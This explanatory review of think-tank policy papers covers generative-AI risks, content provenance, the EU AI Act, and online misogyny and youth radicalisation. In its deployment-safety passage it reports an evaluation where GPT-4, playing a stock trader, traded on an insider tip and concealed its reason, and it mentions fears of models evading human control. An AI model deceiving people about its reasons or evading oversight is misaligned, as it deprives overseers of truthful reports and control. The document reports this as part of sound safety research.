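The first difficulty is that a developer typically trains a model to predict the next piece of text, and the model gains abilities that nobody specifically planned. The experts speculated that these could come to include producing highly persuasive disinformation, carrying out serious cyberattacks and evading human control. A regulator therefore can't rely on a list of a model's intended uses, and a developer may discover a dangerous ability only after release.

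Deployment safety is the problem of making a released model behave as intended. Developers struggle to specify the behaviour they want in every situation, and users look for ways around the safeguards. Gandhi also describes a test in which Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had GPT-4 play a stock trader under pressure. The model acted on an insider tip and then hid its real reason, although nobody had told it to. The test shows that training a model to be honest did not guarantee honesty, but a single constructed scenario can't show how often this would happen in normal use.

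The experts' third problem, proliferation, arises because models are expensive to build but cheap to copy. Once a developer publishes the model itself, it can't recall the copies if someone finds a dangerous use, and users can remove the safeguards. Open release also lets universities and small companies study and adapt models without depending on a few large firms. The experts suggested holding back potentially dangerous models until developers could show that releasing them was safe. That burden of proof is sensible for a model that might help with a major attack but would be excessive for most others.

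### Can AI propaganda change minds?

The primer's evidence on persuasion is now mainly of historical interest. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, an American research centre, tested messages about sanctions on China written by GPT-3, a model two generations older than ChatGPT's successors of 2023. Gandhi reports a "100% increase" in respondents who opposed sanctions after reading five short messages, but he gives no starting figure. A doubling from 10% to 20% would mean something quite different from a doubling from 40% to 80%. People also chose which of GPT-3's messages to use, so the study tested humans and a model working together.

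The fox8 network is evidence that somebody had used such tools. In July 2023 Yang and Menczer of Indiana University described this group of automated Twitter accounts, which appeared to write posts with ChatGPT. The accounts revealed this by posting the chatbot's refusals, including apologies that a request broke OpenAI's content policy. Existing bot-detection methods worked poorly on them. But fox8 posted about cryptocurrency, so it provides little evidence about whether such networks influence voters. It was also discovered because its operators were careless, so nobody could infer from it how many better-run networks existed.

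Gandhi also presents the opposing case. Simon, Altay and Mercier argued in October 2023 that fears about AI misinformation were "overblown", at least in wealthy democracies. They wrote that people there already have access to more falsehoods than they could ever read, so a larger supply changes little, and that the harder problem is that some of them reject reliable information. They also said it was unproven that personalising messages with AI would make them more persuasive.

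Later research supports part of each side. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people in the UK discuss political issues with 19 LLMs. The models shifted opinions, but personalisation added little. Training and instructing a model to persuade made a larger difference, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. The participants had agreed to take part, whereas a real campaign would first have to get people to start the conversation, which is closer to the limit Simon and his co-authors had in mind.

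### Signed records of where a file came from

One of the primer's more promising remedies works on genuine content rather than fakes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), whose members include Microsoft, Adobe, the BBC and Sony, develops a technical standard for recording a file's history. It works roughly like this:

1. A camera or editing program calculates a *hash*, a short string of characters that works as a fingerprint of the file. Changing the file changes the hash.
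2. It puts the hash in a record, called a manifest, with details such as the device used and any edits.
3. It signs the manifest with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can check the signature without knowing the key.
4. If someone edits the file in compatible software, the program adds the edit to the history and signs again.
5. A viewer's software recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If someone has secretly altered the file or the record, the two no longer match.

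A valid record is good evidence of which device or program signed the file. It doesn't show that the picture is a fair account of events, since a real camera can film a staged scene. The record is also easy to lose, because a screenshot creates a new file without it. The method therefore works best when the person sharing the file wants others to verify it, as a news organisation would.

Gandhi warns about people who can't use the standard. Someone with an old phone that doesn't support it might film soldiers abusing a prisoner. If the public has learned to expect a signed record, the soldiers' government can cite its absence to dismiss the video as fake. This would add to what researchers call the *liar's dividend*, the advantage that guilty people gain when everyone knows convincing fakes exist. Tesla's lawyers, for example, argued in a California court that recorded statements by Elon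 Musk might have been deepfakes.

This is a reason for platforms and courts to count a valid signed record in a file's favour without counting a missing one against it. It doesn't seem to be a reason to reject signed records. Viewers, however, may still count a missing record against a file, especially if an app shows a reassuring symbol on some videos and nothing on others.

### Other remedies and their costs

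*Labelling* AI content requires identifying it first. Software was better than people at spotting deepfakes when Gandhi wrote, but he expected generators to learn to evade it. The most promising method for text was a *watermark*, a hidden statistical pattern that works only if the model's developer cooperates. He also notes that a label does little to help the victim of a sexual deepfake, and that fakes can spread through services without central moderation.

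*Proof of personhood* would require people to show that they are human before opening an account, perhaps with an identity document or a video selfie. This would make it harder to run thousands of fake accounts, but also harder to speak anonymously. A dissident has more to lose from this requirement than a foreign intelligence agency, which can obtain false passports or generate the selfie with AI.

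*Algorithmic choice* would let users decide how a platform ranks their feed, possibly by choosing software from competing companies. Gandhi repeats the criticism that some of those companies would deliberately promote false stories to people who want them. The DSA requires an option without profiling, which is a much narrower version of the idea and carries less of this risk.

Gandhi's remedy for general-purpose models was *Constitutional AI*, a training method from the AI company Anthropic. A model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles, and AI feedback based on those principles then helps train the final model. People can read the principles, and fewer workers have to look at disturbing material. But the same method could train a harmful model, and developers might rely too little on human testing. Gandhi also asks whether a company should choose the principles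 at all. Anthropic had consulted about 1,000 Americans on a draft, but this answers only a small part of that objection because the product has users around the world.

### Technical mistakes

The primer is not reliable enough for officials to use as a technical reference. Gandhi states that GPT-4 has 1.7 trillion *parameters*, the numbers adjusted during training. OpenAI has never published the figure, and estimates of that size come from leaks and outside speculation.

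He also attributes image generators such as DALL-E and Midjourney to "General Adversarial Networks". The correct name is *generative* adversarial networks, in which one network makes images and another is trained to distinguish them from real ones. By 2024 the leading image tools mostly used diffusion models, which start with random noise and remove it in steps, guided by the user's description. This matters for detection policy because software trained to detect images from one kind of generator can miss those from another.

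The two papers also disagree on the date of a German footballer's successful claim against the games company Electronic Arts over the use of his likeness. Gandhi gives 2003, while Dorn and colleagues give 2008. None of these errors undermines the main policy arguments, but they suggest that nobody with a technical background checked the text closely.

### What became of the AI Act

Gandhi described the EU's AI Act as it stood on 20 November 2023, when negotiations had stalled over foundation models. France, Germany and Italy wanted codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The Act that the EU adopted in 2024 went further, requiring developers of general-purpose models to document them and publish a summary of their training data. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce serious risks.

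Self-regulation still plays a supporting role, because companies can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. *AI View* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Simmons & Simmons, reports that the EU has set up a taskforce of the code's signatories and that it missed a deadline for guidance on which uses of AI count as "high-risk". Gandhi reported that the European Parliament had wanted that category to include the recommender systems of large social media platforms. The final Act left them out but included AI systems intended to influence how people vote.

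The Act also turned labelling from a proposal into a legal duty. Companies whose systems generate images, audio, video or text must mark the output so that software can detect it. Anyone using AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it, with lighter rules for art and satire. AI-written text on matters of public interest must also be disclosed, unless a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The 2024 text set the rules to start in August 2026, but the Commission later proposed more time for generators already on the market. The rules should make honest companies' output easier to identify, but they will do less about propagandists who run their own models, the group that most concerned ISD.

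The primer's American material went out of date sooner. Gandhi called President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI "by no means toothless" and explained that Congress couldn't simply overturn it. But a new president could revoke it, and Donald Trump did so in January 2025.

### From fake content to chatbots

Of the 16 headlines that ISD listed in Policy Digest #22 in 2025, six were about AI. Three covered new obligations under the AI Act, a warning from German data protection authorities about the Chinese chatbot app DeepSeek, and an Italian competition investigation into Meta's AI in WhatsApp. The others covered a US Senate investigation into explicit exchanges between Meta's AI and minors, a bill against "woke AI" in federal agencies, and UN plans for a scientific panel. None of the six was mainly about deepfakes or election disinformation, which had dominated the primer. Officials were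 now looking at chatbots as products and raising questions about privacy, market power and children.

ISD's own research has moved in the same direction. Its *Emerging Technologies* page lists a 2025 investigation into chatbots that repeat Russian state media and a 2026 study of chatbots' answers to election questions. The page does not present either as DPL work, and the DPL has published no comparable AI paper since the primer.

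The most relevant of these studies, *Radicalisation in Closed Loops* (Dukić, Vela and Venkataramakrishnan, 2026), tests whether a chatbot might encourage extremist beliefs over a long private conversation, a risk that the primer barely covered. It rated about 1,800 responses from 10 chatbots and AI companions to prompts expressing antisemitism, misogyny or hatred of migrants. The UK government's AI Security Institute funded the work.

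Arya, a chatbot from the fringe platform Gab, gave high-risk responses 162 times out of 180. Among mainstream systems the rate was about one in 30, and companion chatbots did worse than general-purpose ones. The average risk score for mainstream systems rose during conversations, from 1.6 to 2.1 on a five-point scale. Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, was the only one that consistently calmed the conversation.

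The researchers wrote the prompts themselves and rated the chatbots' answers, so the results don't show that anyone became more extreme. But they show that testing single answers can miss a problem that develops over several. Dukić and colleagues therefore recommend longer safety tests and stronger safeguards for systems that encourage emotional attachment. They also ask the UK to close a gap in the Online Safety Act, which leaves out many standalone chatbots.

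## What has it recommended on online misogyny and youth radicalisation?

In May and June 2023, a DPL working group discussed the abuse of women online. Its members came from ministries and regulators in Australia, Canada, Germany, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, and academics, charities and technology companies also took part. ISD analyst Sara Bundtzen wrote the paper that followed in September, which carried ISD's usual disclaimer about governments' views.

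In *Misogynistic Pathways to Radicalisation*, Bundtzen defines *online gender-based violence* as any violence, including dehumanising language, directed at people because of their gender identity or expression. Her examples include stalking software, rape threats, *doxing* (publishing someone's address or other private details) and harassment consisting of a single comment. She places them all on one "continuum" with physical violence because she thinks they all stem from beliefs about men's authority over women. This broad definition could help a platform notice when insults are turning into threats. It also classifies some offensive but legal speech as violence.

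### Does misogyny lead to extremism?

Bundtzen wants platforms to treat misogyny as a "gateway and early warning sign" of extremism. She has in mind a route that starts in the *manosphere*, a loose network of online communities hostile to feminism. A man may arrive with fairly mild views, make friends there and gradually become more extreme. He may also meet far-right activists who blame the same enemies.

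There is decent evidence that misogyny and extremism occur together. Far-right and Islamist extremists both want to impose strict roles on women. Some *incels*, men who call themselves involuntarily celibate and blame women for it, also call themselves "stormcels", after the white supremacist website Stormfront. Bundtzen cites a 2023 US Secret Service report on attackers who had a history of domestic violence, misogynistic behaviour or both. Women's Refuge's *NCIWR Violent Extremism Submission* (2022), from New Zealand, quotes research in which hostile sexism and support for violence against women were the factors most strongly associated with support for violent extremism.

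None of this shows that misogyny causes extremism. A study of attackers leaves out the many men with similar views who never attacked anyone. Extremist groups may teach recruits to despise women after they join, or loneliness may push some men towards both misogyny and extremism. Researchers could follow the same people for years to see which beliefs came first. Bundtzen acknowledges gaps in the evidence and asks platforms for data that would make such studies possible. She also notes that scholars disagree about whether incel violence is mainly ideological.

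Most of her advice would still make sense if the causal claim were wrong, because stalking and threats harm their targets whether or not the perpetrator becomes a terrorist. The claim matters more for her proposal that platforms rewrite their policies on terrorist content to recognise misogyny as a path to extremism.

### Six steps for platforms

Bundtzen's recommendations are spread over several lists, but they amount to roughly this procedure:

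1. Measure the abuse. Platforms would publish figures on hate speech by the gender and other characteristics of the people targeted, in categories that outsiders can compare across companies. Vetted researchers would get free or cheap access to public posts in close to real time.
2. Look for weaknesses in the product, with help from people who have experienced abuse. In a 2021 survey, journalists said they could report abusive posts only one at a time, although the abuse came in waves.
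3. Give users better tools. A filter could move abusive messages to a separate folder for a trusted friend to check. Users could report many posts together and save evidence quickly, while abusers would face penalties that rise from warnings to bans.
4. Update the rules and train moderators to recognise coded language, using word lists from local organisations. When a gunman attacked people outside an LGBTQ+ bar in Bratislava in 2022, Facebook had one contracted fact-checker for all of Slovakia.
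5. Test the recommender system, for example by comparing a personalised feed with a chronological one. ISD found that Instagram ranked a transphobic hashtag with 25 posts third among its suggestions, ahead of a harmless one with 183.
6. Tell other platforms about abusers who operate on several services.

Bundtzen says the design measures need more research to show how well they work. Under the sixth step, a platform that wrongly identifies someone as an abuser could also spread its mistake to other companies, a risk she doesn't discuss.

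Automated moderation has a similar problem. Researchers tested Perspective API, a Google tool that scores comments for "toxicity", on tweets by prominent American drag queens. The tool rated many of their accounts as more toxic than those of white nationalists, because it did not account for how LGBTQ+ people use words that would normally be insults. A platform that relied on these scores could silence some of the people it was trying to protect. Bundtzen therefore wants human oversight and further testing.

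### A worked example: sexual deepfakes

Bundtzen mentions sexual deepfakes only briefly, as one kind of *image-based sexual abuse*, which means making, sharing or threatening to share intimate images of someone without their consent. She offers no separate remedy for deepfakes, but her general steps can be applied to them. Suppose someone makes a fake sex video of a local councillor and posts it on Telegram, and other users spread it on X and Instagram.

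X and Instagram would already be counting such cases and recording whom they affect. The councillor could report all the copies together, save the links as evidence and let a colleague read her messages for her. Moderators would have to consider whether she consented as well as whether viewers might think the video was real, because a video that everyone knows is fake can still humiliate her. Engineers would check whether a search for her name brought up the video or an abusive hashtag. The companies would alert each other to the accounts spreading it.

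These measures would probably limit the damage, but they depend on platforms cooperating. When Bundtzen wrote, Telegram had no policy on hate speech and no ban on doxing, and its terms of service didn't cover private channels. Her measures also apply only after somebody has made the video. She wrote for social media platforms, so she has no advice for the companies whose AI tools generate such images.

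ISD's *Fostering Healthy Masculinities* (2025), the DPL's next paper on misogyny, adds a few examples of what companies and governments have done. Twitch changed its rules on synthetic intimate images after audits found gaps, and India requires online services to remove deepfakes and sexual images shared without consent. The dating app Bumble uses AI to blur nude pictures in private chats, which protects users who receive unwanted pictures but does little for women whose faces are used in fake ones.

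### From platforms to boys

ISD published the second paper on 9 December 2025, after holding three online meetings that September with the UK's Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office. Officials from Australia, Canada, the UK and the European Commission attended, including some from the UK's Home Office and Ofcom. ISD thanks dozens of charities, universities and international bodies for taking part, but no technology companies.

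In 2023 Bundtzen addressed nearly all her recommendations to platforms, though she accepted that they couldn't solve misogyny alone. The 2025 brief repeats the demand for safer design and adds a prevention programme for boys and young men. UN Women's *Engaging men, ending violence* (2026) similarly treats men and boys as bystanders and allies as well as potential perpetrators.

ISD argues that the manosphere harms its own audience. Influencers sell boys risky investment schemes, testosterone boosters and advice on changing their faces. Boys are also victims of sexual extortion, and the belief that men should be tough can stop them from asking for help. In research by Movember, 63% of young men regularly engaged with "men and masculinity" influencers, and those who did reported more distress and more negative attitudes towards women. This is another association, and unhappy young men may be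 more likely to look for such influencers.

ISD's main recommendations are for four groups:

- Governments should teach consent, gender equality and responsible conduct online in schools, and train teachers and youth workers. Regulators should make sure that platforms' risk assessments cover gender-based harms.
- Platforms should pay particular attention to text and voice chat in games, and make it easier for users to seek help.
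- Funders should support projects for several years instead of paying for short pilots, and should also pay for evaluation.
- Charities and researchers should test their programmes rigorously and help companies design safer products.

### Do the programmes work?

The brief reviews dozens of interventions, but few come with figures. These are the most informative:

| Intervention | Result reported by ISD | Main limitation |
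|---|---|---|
| Prompts to Twitter users about offensive posts | 9% decided not to post and 22% edited the tweet | Unlikely to stop deliberate abusers |
| Minerva, an automated moderator on the gaming platform FACEIT | Toxic messages fell by 20% in a month, from about 2.28 million to 1.82 million | No comparison group or total number of messages |
| Filtering offensive comments on Nextdoor, a neighbourhood network | Their visibility fell by 12% | Users' behaviour did not change significantly |
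| Coaching Boys Into Men, for school athletes | In a study of 973 participants, they were less likely to report committing sexual harassment a year later | Relies on boys' own reports |
| Beyond Equality's workshops with UK football clubs | 90% felt better equipped for difficult conversations | Measures confidence, not conduct |
| Kiddo, an educational game for children aged 10 to 13 | 210 pupils in Mexico became better at recognising gender stereotypes | Recognising a stereotype may not change behaviour |

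Coaching Boys Into Men has the best evidence in the table for lasting change, because the researchers asked about conduct a year after the programme. The FACEIT figures are weaker than they look because they compare August with September, when many young players go back to school, so some of the fall could reflect less gaming. None of the six results shows whether a boy became less likely to join an extremist group, the concern that led the DPL to take up misogyny in 2023.

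For some larger programmes, ISD mainly reports attendance. The Man Cave, for instance, has worked with more than 95,000 young men in Australia, but that figure doesn't measure whether it helped them. ISD also cites a UK-funded study of violence prevention in 12 African and Asian countries, which found that people who took part in community projects passed on new ideas to neighbours who had not taken part. The finding is encouraging, but the projects were not designed to reduce online misogyny.

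ISD acknowledges most of these weaknesses. It describes many school programmes as short and poorly measured, and reports that systematic reviews have found "limited or mixed evidence of durable norm change". It recommends longer funding with better evaluation. But it also recommends adding the subject to national curricula now, and doesn't explain how governments should choose between programmes before better studies exist. One sensible approach would be to introduce a programme in some schools first and compare them with similar schools that are still waiting for it.

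Some of the participants also had a stake in the conclusions. Beyond Equality, Equimundo and Movember provided speakers for the meetings, and the brief presents their work favourably. ISD names its own Young Digital Leaders programme among projects that "sustain behavioural change", but reports no result for it.

### Stigma and lawful speech

Treating misogyny as an early warning sign could put many boys under suspicion who would never plan an attack. Suppose that 10,000 boys hold misogynistic views and ten of them will later plan an attack. If schools reported all 10,000, they would be reporting 9,990 boys who would never do so. *E-Scan 39*, published by ANZPAA, a police advisory body for Australia and New Zealand, warns that badly judged interventions can reinforce the grievances behind radicalisation, especially among the young.

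The 2025 brief gives good advice for the classroom. It recommends against immediately punishing boys for misogynistic remarks, and cites guidance for teachers on "acknowledging without validating" them, for example by asking a boy why he believes what he said. Students in research by Monash University also preferred discussion to anger, but thought their teachers were unprepared for it. ISD does not say when a remark is serious enough for a teacher to report it to the police or a counter-extremism programme, although a mistake in that decision would do a boy the most harm.

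ISD's language may also cause trouble. It wants programmes to "systematically dismantle patriarchal power structures" and treats this feminist analysis as settled. Many parents would support lessons on consent but reject that account of society, and some boys would take it as an accusation. ISD seems aware that boys may react this way, since it cites a warning against dividing men into the "well-meaning" and the "sexist". Some women's groups may worry instead that work with boys will take money from services for women. ISD says it should not, and wants programmes for men to be accountable to women's organisations.

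The objection about free speech applies more strongly to the 2023 paper. Bundtzen wants moderators to catch "veiled and coded" misogyny, but a hostile joke about feminism and a disguised threat can be hard to tell apart, especially with software. She insists that platforms respect freedom of expression and privacy, and she wants properly funded appeals. Those safeguards would correct some mistakes, but they don't define where an offensive opinion becomes abuse.

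Education and user-controlled filters avoid much of this difficulty because nobody has to remove a lawful post. But ISD also complained in 2025 that "harmful but legal" content circulates without binding standards, and it didn't specify what those standards should require. Its position on private messages is similarly unclear, since it cited the charity Chayn's defence of strong encryption as a protection for abuse survivors, then listed encrypted channels among the places that most need intervention.

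### The 2026 group on youth radicalisation

ISD says its 2026 working group with Public Safety Canada is about "emerging trends in youth radicalisation". ISD's *Kids Online Safety* topic page, which has entries up to 3 December 2026, lists no policy brief from the group.

CTV News' *Youth radicalization rising in Canada* reports that nearly one in ten investigations by Canada's security intelligence service now involves at least one person under 18. In April 2026 the public safety minister told the Senate that youth radicalisation was among his top priorities, as the Senate of Canada's *Question Period* (2026) records.

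### Who has taken up the papers?

The clearest official notice of the 2023 paper is the European Commission's *Misogynistic Pathways to Radicalisation* (2026), an entry dated 11 March in an online collection of learning resources on radicalisation. According to the entry, PPHS, a Polish security organisation, proposed the paper for the collection. The entry's description repeats sentences from ISD's summary. In July the Commission added an ISD webinar on a similar subject, which PPHS had also suggested. The listings make ISD's work easier for practitioners to find, but they aren't evidence that the Commission agrees with it or that anyone has used it.

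ASIS International's *Fast Facts* (2026) summarised parts of the 2025 brief for security professionals, and Next Gen Men, a Canadian charity, included the brief in its online library.

ISD has also continued the work with the Christchurch Call, whose community took part in the 2023 group. The Call is an initiative by governments and technology companies against terrorist content online. In May 2026 ISD released a toolkit on misogyny, hate and violent extremism, which ISD's *Toolkit launch* describes as the first product of a consortium led by the Christchurch Call Foundation. The organisations that discussed the subject in 2023 still seem interested in it, but the toolkit is another ISD publication and isn't evidence that a platform or government has adopted the earlier recommendations.
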